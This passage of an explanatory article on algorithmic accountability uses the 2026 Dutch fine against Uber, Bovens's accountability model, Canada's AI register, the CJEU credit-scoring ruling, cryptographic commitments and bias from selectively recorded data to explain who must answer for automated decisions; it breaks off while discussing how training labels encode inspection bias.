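# Algorithmic accountability: who answers for automated decisions

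## What algorithmic accountability means

Algorithmic accountability is the demand that some person or organisation explain and justify an automated decision's effects on people, and face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. It arises wherever software heavily influences who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a visa. Scholars of public administration developed the core idea with ministers and civil servants in mind, and journalists, lawyers and computer scientists later applied it to software.

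### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software shut drivers out of their accounts. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, traces the investigation to complaints from 171 French drivers. A human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took their complaint to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case had already led to two smaller fines: 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and 290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the European Union.

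The third and largest fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. It suspended accounts that had low ratings or showed signs of fraud, such as a needless detour that raised the fare. The authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers lost their income from Uber as soon as they were blocked. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, forbids decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless an exemption applies and safeguards are in place. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that Uber broke the law because no human was involved between the score and the removal. Uber was otherwise free to score and remove drivers. The authority also found that Uber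 had told drivers too little about how the process worked.

Uber disputes much of this. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Toby Sterling of Reuters reported the company's defence that its policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated a permanent removal. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the practice affected. The authority in any case started from Uber's turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

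By October 2026 Uber had stopped the practice and appealed, and no court had given a final ruling. The fine may well be reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines had been overturned in court or was still being challenged.

### Algorithms, models and automated decisions

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem. A person can write the instructions out in full. For example, a hypothetical rule could close a driver's account if their average rating stays below 4.5 for a month. Anyone who reads that rule knows what it does and can argue about whether 4.5 is fair.

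A learned model's rule comes from past cases instead of being written by a person. Suppose a company wants to detect fraudulent trips. Its developers collect training data on, say, 100,000 past trips, recording a few facts about each, such as the extra distance driven and the number of cancellations that day. They also give each trip a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict. Here, the label records whether staff judged the trip fraudulent. In the simplest kind of model, a trip's score is a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a fact about the trip and each *w* is a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then scores new trips, and somebody picks the threshold above which an account is frozen.

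A model's weights are calculated from data, but people choose the past cases it learns from, the facts recorded about each case, the label it learns to predict and the threshold for a decision. Someone who demands an explanation can ask about any of those choices.

A score becomes part of an automated decision when a consequence for a person depends on it, whether software imposes the consequence directly or an employee does so by largely following the software's output. Maranke Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, sorts systems by how much control people have over them. A human "in the loop" must consent before the system acts. A human "on the loop" watches and can stop a system that otherwise runs by itself. With the human "out of the loop", there is no human oversight. Uber and the Dutch authority disagree, in effect, about which of these describes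 the permanent removals. Whether the software counted as artificial intelligence doesn't affect their dispute, because the rule applies equally to a hand-written threshold and a learned model.

### Bovens's definition

Most research on algorithmic accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union rather than software. Bovens wanted a test for whether an official or a public body was accountable, because he thought the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He broke this definition into seven elements, and the Uber case has all of them.

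| Bovens's element | In the Uber case |
|---|---|
| 1. A relationship between an actor and a forum | Uber is the actor, the Dutch authority the forum |
| 2. The actor is under an obligation | The GDPR binds Uber and gives the authority power over it |
| 3. To explain and justify | Uber points to human review, brief suspensions and a way to contest them |
| 4. Its conduct | Closing accounts by software, and telling drivers too little about it |
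| 5. The forum can pose questions | The authority investigated, and analysed the evidence together with the CNIL |
| 6. The forum can pass judgement | It found breaches of two GDPR rules |
| 7. The actor may face consequences | The fine, now under appeal |

A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the actor's superior, and one case can involve several forums. Reuters acted as an informal forum when it obtained the decision and asked Uber to respond to it. In the appeal, the authority becomes the actor and has to justify the fine to a court.

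The same test gives a different result for the drivers. According to the authority, the software judged them and the consequence followed at once, without warning and before anyone had heard their side. Elements six and seven were present, but three and five were missing. Uber replies that drivers could contest a suspension afterwards. Much of the anger about automated decisions is about cases like this, in which people face consequences without a chance to explain themselves and those who set up the system don't explain themselves either.

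Bovens meant the test to exclude publicity addressed to no one in particular and explanations that the actor was free to withhold. It also excludes consultation, which happens before a decision, because an account comes afterward. He adds that transparency helps a forum but does not provide one.

Scholars disagree about the seventh element, the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, or those three plus a verdict. Bovens agrees with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom that sanctions must be possible. He argues that this possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". An actor that can't be sanctioned can hand over whatever information it likes and leave. The sanction only has to be possible, so Uber would still have been accountable if a court cancelled its fine.

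Bovens nevertheless wrote "consequences" where others write "sanctions". An ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress, and some forums praise or reward. The consequence may also come from a different body, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then presses the minister. Bovens also counts bad publicity, even having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and on that reading nearly all large companies meet the seventh element. Meeting it shows that a consequence was possible, but not whether it was heavy enough to change anything.

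*Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021), a paper on expressing accountability through causal models, uses a narrower definition from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, in which the forum may punish an actor only for failing to inform or explain. If Uber had told the regulator on the first day that software closed the accounts and nobody checked, it would have met its duty under Lindberg's definition, and a fine for the practice itself would be ordinary law enforcement. Under Bovens's definition, that fine would be the last stage of the accountability relationship. Lindberg's version usefully separates whether an actor explained a practice from whether the practice was allowed. But the drivers wanted more than an honest explanation of how they had lost their income, and a definition that requires only that actors inform and explain leaves out a large part of what people mean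 when they call for algorithmic accountability.

### A relationship or a virtue

In looser everyday usage, calling a company accountable often just means that it behaves openly, fairly and with some care for the people it affects. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, the relationship he defined three years earlier. He finds the first usage mostly in American debate and the second in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholarship. As an example of the first, he cites Melvin Dubnick's count of bills in the US Congress with "accountability" in their titles. Between 2001 and 2006 there were 50 to 70 in each two-year term, including an Arafat Accountability Act, and most of them hardly used the word after the title.

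When an Uber spokesperson says that the company takes drivers' rights seriously, the spokesperson is claiming accountability as a virtue. That claim is hard to check because people disagree about what good conduct requires, and the standard varies with the role and the period. Whether a regulator can question and fine Uber, however, is a matter of fact. A company may behave decently without answering to anyone, or be thoroughly accountable and still behave badly and be punished for it.

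O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) argue that the narrow sense, which is built around a forum, misses the less formal places where people answer to one another, and they add two, the "agora" and the "bazaar". This case has something like a bazaar, since passengers held drivers to account through star ratings long before any regulator took an interest. Still, the narrow sense is more useful for deciding who must answer for an automated decision, because we can find out that a particular decision fails it.

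### Responsibility, liability and answerability

People often use three related terms to mean accountability. Responsibility means deserving blame or praise, or having a duty to put things right. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame. Answerability is the duty to reply to questions, so it is only one part of accountability. Bovens notes that French, German and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent for "accountability" and do not separate it from responsibility. English has a word for each, but speakers often use them interchangeably.

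An invented case pulls the four apart. A city buys software that screens welfare claims, and the software wrongly stops a woman's payments.

- A programmer at the supplier noticed the fault during testing and kept quiet. She is responsible. No law makes her pay, and no one who could question her knows that she exists.
- A statute obliges the city to repay any wrongly stopped benefit with interest, whoever was at fault. The city is liable, and it would be so even if every official had acted with perfect care and nobody ever asked for an explanation.
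- A clerk on the telephone line has to tell callers what their file contains. He is answerable. He had no part in the error, and the callers can neither judge him nor do anything to him.
- The councillor in charge of welfare took office after the purchase. She must explain the affair to the city council, which may remove her. She is accountable, though she is not to blame and owes no money.

The councillor is also answerable, because giving an account requires taking questions. The other separations are complete, and they matter because settling one of the four can look like settling them all. Uber's fine is a form of liability, but none of it goes to the drivers. Sterling reports that the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

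### Where the term came from

Bovens follows Dubnick in tracing the word "accountability" to Norman England, where William I in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they held, for the record that became the Domesday Book. Subjects then accounted to the sovereign, but citizens now expect the authorities to account to them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in the 1990s about the barriers to accountability that computing creates. The term "algorithmic accountability" caught on later, largely through the work of Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher in computational journalism. He argued in a 2013 essay for *The Atlantic* and a 2015 journal article that algorithms had become a kind of power that reporters should investigate, even when companies kept the workings hidden. In 2016 he and Jennifer Stark published such an investigation of Uber in *The Washington Post*. Areas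 of Washington with more white residents seemed to get shorter waiting times, but the analysis showed only a correlation and did not establish the cause.

In these years, people commonly used "algorithmic accountability" to mean something close to openness. Daniel Neyland's *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* (2016) describes a public discussion in which transparency would, at least in theory, let people call an algorithm and its makers into question. It remained vague who would question them and with what power.

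Wieringa's review filled in much of that. Wieringa gathered 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, picked out 93 as the core, and sorted them under Bovens's headings: actor, forum, the relationship between them, the content of the account, and the consequences. The search deliberately included work on ethics and regulation that never used the phrase "algorithmic accountability". After the review, Bovens's model became the dominant one in the field. A drawback of sorting a literature under one scholar's headings is that it tends to look as if it had always been about them. But computer science needed some definition, since *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* reports that most technical work on accountability gave either none or one from a dictionary.

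Wieringa called the term "inherently vague" and proposed a definition that broadens Bovens's. It describes a "networked account" that follows a system from design to use. Several actors owe explanations, including those who commission, develop or use the system, and several forums inside or outside the organisation may ask for them. An account may be "modular", covering one aspect of the system, or "integral", covering all of it. One or more actors may then face consequences.

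### When the conduct is a system's output

Bovens's fourth element is the actor's conduct. When a manager dismisses a driver, the conduct is the decision itself, and a forum can ask the manager for reasons. When software closes the driver's account, nobody at the company may have known that the driver existed. The conduct that remains to be justified is a set of earlier decisions that applied to every driver: what counts as a suspicious detour, where to put the threshold, and whether a person would look before an account closed.

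An explanation therefore has to cover both why the system produced this output for this person and why the organisation let such outputs take effect. Uber's public defence, which cites policies, review and the small numbers involved, deals almost entirely with why the organisation let the outputs take effect. A driver who took a detour because a road was closed needs to know why the system produced its output in their case.

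Bovens anticipated part of this problem when he and Stavros Zouridis described how computer systems in government reduce the discretion of civil servants. A "street-level" official weighs each case, a "screen-level" official works within what the software allows, and in a "system-level" bureaucracy the software has replaced the official. Discretion moves to the people who specify the system, whom the public rarely meets and whom the old lines of accountability may not reach. For example, lowering the threshold in a fraud model catches more fraud but also freezes a larger number of honest drivers, so somebody has to decide how many such errors are acceptable. Wieringa cites work showing that specifications often omit this balance, which means developers may settle an ethical question without noticing it.

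Uber is a comparatively easy case because the authority could treat one corporate group as the actor. The welfare city is harder because it bought its software from a supplier. The supplier can explain the model and the city can explain how it used the scores, but two good accounts may still not explain why the woman's payments stopped if the reason lies in how the model and the city's use of it interacted. Modular accounts can easily leave such gaps, so it is worth deciding in advance who must give the integral account.

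Wieringa observes that if accountability follows delegation, and officials now delegate to systems, there is a certain logic in holding the systems themselves accountable. Bovens's elements make this difficult. A fraud model cannot be under an obligation and has no money, office or reputation to lose, so it fails the second and seventh elements, which leaves people and organisations as the possible actors. Those people may have been unable to predict what their model would do. That makes it difficult to blame them, but it is a smaller obstacle to requiring them to explain why they relied on the model.

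The forum's task also changes, because questioning a scoring system, unlike questioning a manager, requires records of its inputs and outputs and someone who can read them. The French drivers knew their accounts had closed, but they needed help from PersonalData.io to seek data on how the software had treated them. Their complaint reached the CNIL in 2020, and the ruling on the automated decisions took another six years.

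## Why transparency is not the same as accountability

The French drivers had to fight for records of how Uber's software had treated them, and many proposals for controlling automated decisions aim mainly at this lack of transparency. They call for organisations to release source code, list their systems in a public register or post their risk assessments. Bovens counts open government and freedom of information among the prerequisites of accountability, but he doesn't think they are enough, since no particular forum has to examine what an actor has disclosed.

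Suppose the city that wrongly stopped a woman's welfare payments publishes everything about its screening software, including the code, the training data, the threshold and a monthly count of errors. A volunteer helps her read the files, and they discover that the model treats a missed rent payment as a sign of fraud. She writes to the city to complain. If no official has to reply and no court or ombudsman can hear her complaint, the city can ignore her and change nothing.

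A secret system can be more accountable than a transparent one. Tax authorities have good reason to hide the signs they look for when choosing returns to audit, because tax evaders would use that information to avoid detection. Suppose a taxpayer sues, claiming that an official singled her out. A judge makes the authority produce its rule in a closed hearing, questions the person in charge and can cancel the audit. The public learns nothing about the rule, but the authority has had to justify itself to a court with power over it. The drawback for the taxpayer is that she has to trust the judge's understanding of a rule she can't see.

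Transparency also depends on accountability. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) describe transparency as information passively available before anyone asks for it. They doubt that demands for transparency can have much effect unless somebody can hold an organisation to account for failing to provide it.

### What disclosure leaves out

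The best-known critique of transparency in this field is Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018). It questions the rarely stated assumption that observing a system produces knowledge of it, and that this knowledge makes it possible to govern the system. It lists ten ways this reasoning can fail.

Several of the limits of transparency concern power. Exposure changes an organisation's conduct only if it can hurt the organisation. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because information is hard to trace to its source once it enters their market. If a corrupt practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may become more cynical. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it as if they were comparing products in a shop, even though a welfare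 claimant can't take her claim to a different city.

An organisation can hide important records by releasing them among far too many others, for example by printing everything on hundreds of reams of paper. Full disclosure can also expose vulnerable people or invade their privacy. Ananny and Crawford point out that there are options between total openness and total secrecy. Edward Snowden, for example, gave his documents on US surveillance to selected journalists and let them decide what the public needed to see.

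People with complete access to a system may still not understand it. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and engineers who could inspect every part of the system could not pinpoint the fault. Many systems also change constantly, so whatever an organisation publishes describes the system only at one moment.

Some of these limits count more heavily against disclosure than others. A better publication could fix the flooding, and regular updates would help with the changes. But no improvement in the documents would give the woman on welfare someone who has to answer her. Ananny and Crawford sensibly recommend examining the whole system, including the people and institutions around the software, instead of only the code. Their advice leaves open who should examine it and with what authority.

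Defenders of disclosure can reply that it still deters and informs. The deterrence argument goes back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in the 1790s that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". But publishing a monthly error count gives a city a reason to keep the number down only if the city expects someone, such as a local newspaper, to read it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) state this condition in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*: "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

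The argument that disclosure informs is stronger, because information can help create a forum where none existed. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) calls on companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms to keep a public, plain-language register of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers, including how much each input matters to a decision. The campaigners argue that if all workers had the same information, they would understand their shared situation and could bargain over it collectively. A union that can bargain over a scoring rule is a forum in Bovens's sense, or close to one. However, its leverage comes from its members, and the campaigners themselves call transparency necessary but no "silver bullet".

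### Canada's register of government AI

In November 2025, Canada's federal government released its first public register of artificial intelligence, which covers 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses every entry. It counts what can be counted, such as who built each system, and sorts the written descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion left to staff. It also treats what departments left out as evidence.

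A reader can learn a good deal from the register. Departments built 43.3% of the systems themselves and got 38.1% from outside vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in use. Government employees were the intended users of 86.3%, but a tool for employees can still have serious effects on everyone else. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods, and it uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. The agency disclosed almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't find out whether officers can ignore it or must act on it.

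Departments seldom described how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. For 24.4% of the systems, they did not specify the data used. Some called their systems pilots or experiments, but many mentioned no risk of error, even for tasks such as classification, where errors are certain. Few entries had a completed impact assessment, although government policy requires one for automated decisions. Das and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a published assessment.

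Chinook, a well-known system, doesn't appear in the register by name. Immigration officers have used it since 2018 to condense visa applications into summaries they can process quickly, and lawyers have complained that the resulting refusals are generic. The immigration department says Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that makes no decisions and isn't AI. The researchers could not tell whether officials had left it out or listed it under another name. A register of "AI" is open to disputes about what counts as AI, unlike the GDPR rule in the Uber case.

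The researchers read documents and did not examine the systems or interview staff, so they can show that a department failed to describe its training but not that it provided none. They also used judgment to sort the descriptions and did not measure how often separate readers would agree. Still, the main gaps are easy to confirm from the fields they describe, which include a system's name, purpose, users, status, data sources and vendor. A department could fill in all of these fields without telling anyone how often the system is wrong or where to appeal.

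The study also partly supports the defenders of disclosure. Without the government's published register, outsiders could not have counted Microsoft's contracts or noticed that Chinook was not listed. But they had no way to make any department explain what they found.

### A published assessment and the people it concerns

A register entry is short, so a long document about a single system might be a fairer test of disclosure. Das and a partly different team ran such a test on the software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared what the department had published about the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

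The system uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about an application that lead to a result. It sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some straightforward applicants eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible and makes the final decision, without seeing the system's rules or analysis.

The department had completed Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Only nine of the risk questions asked for an explanation at any length. The answers placed the system at level two of four (moderate impact), and the department judged that the system had "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. It also published a review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency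 but recommended experimenting with more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

To see what applicants understood, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped most of them into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts. Applicants were trying to work out the criteria from one another's results. One poster described a friend who was refused a visa for a four-hour layover. He had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, but the refusal letter called his finances insufficient, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times, after the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once wondered whether to apply again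 before the birth or wait, in case another refusal hurt their chances later.

The published documents would not have helped applicants much. They give little detail about which facts the system uses, how it separates simple applications from complex ones, or how this sorting affects waiting times. The department reported that it had processes for testing for bias and keeping audit trails, but it had not made many of the underlying documents public. It also said the system's process was not difficult to interpret or explain. That may be true for a reviewer who has the decision tree, but applicants don't have access to it.

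The Reddit posts are weaker evidence about the system itself. People who post about visas are not a representative sample of applicants, and those with bad news probably post more. More importantly, officers make every refusal, so the puzzle about the layover concerns a human decision that no assessment of the sorting software could have explained. The posts about delay are more relevant because the system speeds up simple cases and so may affect who waits longest, but they can't show that it did. The comparison does show that the department's documents were useful to auditors and reviewers, but an applicant who read every page would still not know the reason for their own result.

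### The right to an explanation

In the European Union, the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means in February 2025, in the Dun and Bradstreet Austria case. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract that would have cost about 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun and Bradstreet, even though CK's credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). Dun and Bradstreet gave her only a limited explanation and invoked trade secrecy. A court order already required it to explain, and the judges handling its enforcement asked the EU court how much the company had to tell her (Antunes, 2025).

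According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the judges required the company to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell a person how far the result would have changed with different data. For example, it could tell a hypothetical applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of four months.

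The ruling therefore requires the company to give CK information about her own case. This is different from publication, and may involve less information than a public register or a release of source code would contain. The words "actually applied" matter here because a general description of credit scoring would not explain why someone with a good score failed the check.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that this rule breaches EU law. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed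 procedure. Dun and Bradstreet must therefore disclose its formula to the forum, though it may be able to withhold it from competitors and even from CK.

### Proving that a rule was followed

A judge who examines a company's secret rule behind closed doors still needs to know that the company used it. Someone could have written a more respectable version after the complaint arrived, and neither examining the rule alone nor publishing it would remove that doubt. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), by a team of computer scientists and lawyers, explains why source code settles less than people expect and proposes a better approach.

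Even experts can read source code, the text that programmers write, and misjudge what it will do. The Heartbleed flaw, which threatened the security of most internet users, remained for two years in code that anyone could read. The code for a learned model reveals even less, because it shows how the model was trained, while the rule the model follows is in its weights. A program's behaviour can also depend on the time of day or the version of other software it relies on. If a system keeps learning, the copy its owner released may be out of date before anyone finishes reading it.

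Even someone who understands the code perfectly cannot tell from it whether the organisation ran that code. Many election officials in the United States have used updated voting software instead of the version the government had tested and certified. Similarly, a taxpayer facing an audit may worry that the tax authority did not select her by the rule it claims to have used. Kroll and colleagues wanted authorities to be able to prove "procedural regularity", which means that an authority fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, applied the same rule to everyone, and can reproduce each result.

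The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose a tax authority has written its rule for choosing audits in a file, *P*. It picks a long random key, *k*, and computes

*c* = *H*(*k*, *P*),

where *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The authority prints *c* in a newspaper before any tax returns arrive. Nobody can work out the rule from *c*. Nor can anyone, in practice, find a different file and key that produce the same *c*, so the authority can't swap the rule later.

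If a taxpayer sues, the authority gives *P* and *k* to the judge, and an expert repeats the calculation. A match with the string in the newspaper proves that the file existed on the day of publication and has not changed since. If an official had added a line after the returns arrived, to target a particular neighbour by postcode and month of birth, the strings would not match.

A commitment has two weaknesses. First, the authority might refuse to open it, or might have sealed a meaningless file. The judge would then know that the authority had misbehaved but not how, and could assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. Second, if the disclosed rule matches the commitment, that proves only that the rule existed, while the taxpayer wants to know whether the authority applied it to her.

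To close that gap, the authority can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic illustration, Anna has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Her friend Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

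Proofs about decision rules use much harder mathematics, but a false claim still almost certainly fails the checks. For each taxpayer, the authority publishes three commitments: *A* to the rule, *B* to the data on her tax return and *C* to the outcome. It then proves that applying the rule in *A* to the data in *B* produces the outcome in *C*, without revealing the contents of any of them. Anyone can check the proof, and taxpayers can compare their copies of *A* to confirm that the authority used the same rule for everybody. The authority can also prove some facts about the rule, such as that a different gender would not have changed a person's result.

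Random selection needs an extra safeguard. Some authorities choose partly by lottery, and a dishonest official could rerun the lottery until the name they wanted came up, since each run would look legitimate by itself. A US court convicted a lottery association's employee who had installed software on the system that drew the numbers and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. Kroll and colleagues propose that the computer derive all its random choices from a single starting number, called a seed, which nobody controls. For instance, the authority could combine a number it committed to long before with another that each applicant writes on the form. Anyone with the seed can then replay the draw.

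None of these methods shows that the rule is fair. The tax authority could commit in advance to auditing everyone in the city's poorest postcode and nobody else, apply that rule without exception, and pass every proof. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. Replying to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues that bias often comes from broader social processes instead of the code, so technical tools can't guarantee its absence. For example, a score proven to ignore gender may still rely on other facts that differ between men and women.

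The proof also does not check whether the data are correct. If a clerk mistyped the taxpayer's income, the proof would confirm that the authority had correctly applied its rule to the wrong number. It also gives her no reason for the result. The EU court's ruling would give CK a reason, but no mathematical assurance that it was the real one. Proofs and explanations would work well together, but an organisation has to build the commitments into its system before it makes any decisions, so nobody could have added one to CK's case after the phone company turned her down.

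### The records that an account needs

A commitment can protect a record from later changes, but somebody first has to decide what to record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which show what it did, and records about it, which show how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. In the welfare case, the first kind would include the woman's data on the day her payments stopped, the version of the model, her score and what the clerk did with it. The second kind would include the city's reasons for buying the software, the test results, the training manual for clerks and the name of whoever chose the threshold. A court needs the first kind to find out why the system flagged her, and the second to judge whether the city should have relied on it.

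The records also have to be accurate, relevant to the forum's questions and intelligible to the people who will read them. The law generally forbids organisations to keep personal data they don't need, but keeping too little can also cause problems. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it had not recognised. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

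The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems about what their organisations record in practice. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it kept some records by hand. The most common purpose, at 74%, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Only 31% mentioned complying with laws and regulations. A regulator who asks for an account will therefore often receive records designed for another purpose.

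Keeping records can also change the conduct they describe. The computer scientist Philip Agre argued in 1993 that before a company can track work by computer, it has to reorganise the work into steps a computer can register. He called this "capture". Chappidi and colleagues extend his idea to records kept for accountability, with office attendance as their example. An employer that monitors staff by their badge swipes may have to document how the monitoring works. Employees then learn that only the swipe counts, so some swipe in, have a coffee and go home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant it had to record departures as well.

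In the survey, 58 of the 100 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some reported that colleagues had become more careful, which partly supports Bentham. But 23 said that employees had resisted or tried to evade the record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisation also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

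These figures are rough. The respondents came from an online survey platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and nobody checked their answers. The questions also covered record-keeping in general, so some of the resistance was probably to ordinary supervision at work. Even so, the altered data shows why an auditor can't simply trust a log. Regular commitments would expose anyone who rewrote an old entry, but not someone who originally entered a false figure.

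The people a system judges have their own reasons to be wary of better records. In the survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about the system's users. An Uber driver who wants to contest a suspension for a suspicious detour needs a detailed record of the trip, but Uber could use the same record to watch drivers more closely.

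## How bias in past data becomes bias in decisions

Records that are truthful and protected from tampering can still lead an organisation to the wrong conclusions, because they cover only what its staff looked at. A model trained on such records may treat two groups differently without anyone intending it. This can happen in four steps: staff check some people more than others, developers choose a label that reflects those checks, other facts about people reveal their group, and the model's decisions then determine what goes into the next training data.

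In an invented example, a city pays benefits to 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The base rate of fraud, the share of people committing it, is 10% in both groups, or 100 people in each. Inspectors have always been more suspicious of group A, so they check 400 of its members and only 100 members of group B. They pick people at random within each group and catch every fraud among those they check. They find 40 cases in group A and 10 in group B.

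### Who gets recorded

Every case in the city's files is genuine, yet the files contain four times as many frauds from group A as from group B. The whole difference comes from the number of checks. Another 60 people in group A and 90 in group B are committing fraud, but they don't appear in the files because nobody checked them.

Police records can have the same weakness. In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. No complete count of drug crime exists, so they built an artificial population resembling the city's and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each small area took drugs. The estimated rate of drug use hardly varied across the city, but arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the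 areas outside them.

Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked. She wrote that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. A party may be in another neighbourhood, so the estimate is rough, but parties seem unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

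Sometimes an organisation can't fill the gaps in its records because its own decision prevented the outcome it wants to know about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court or committed another crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a model's accuracy may be overstated where it matters most if it is measured only on known outcomes, for example if the people refused bail would not have reoffended.

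When an organisation turns people away, its data lacks the outcomes they would have had. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes measuring a model's fairness only on the people it accepted as the naive approach. One alternative is to have a second model predict the missing outcomes, but that model may make the same mistakes if it also learns from accepted people.

The problem is easier in the invented city because the inspectors chose people at random within each group. Dividing frauds by checks therefore gives the right fraud rate for both groups, 10% (40 out of 400 and 10 out of 100). If the inspectors had picked whoever looked most suspicious, the people they checked would have differed from the rest, and these rates could be misleading.

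### What the label measures

The city wants to predict fraud, but its files show only the fraud that inspectors found. The developers label everyone with a recorded case as fraudulent and everyone else as honest, including the 1,500 people nobody checked. The model therefore learns a risk of 40 in 1,000, or 4%, for group A and 10 in 1,000, or 1%, for group B. If they had trained it only on the 500 people inspectors checked, it would have learned 10% for both.

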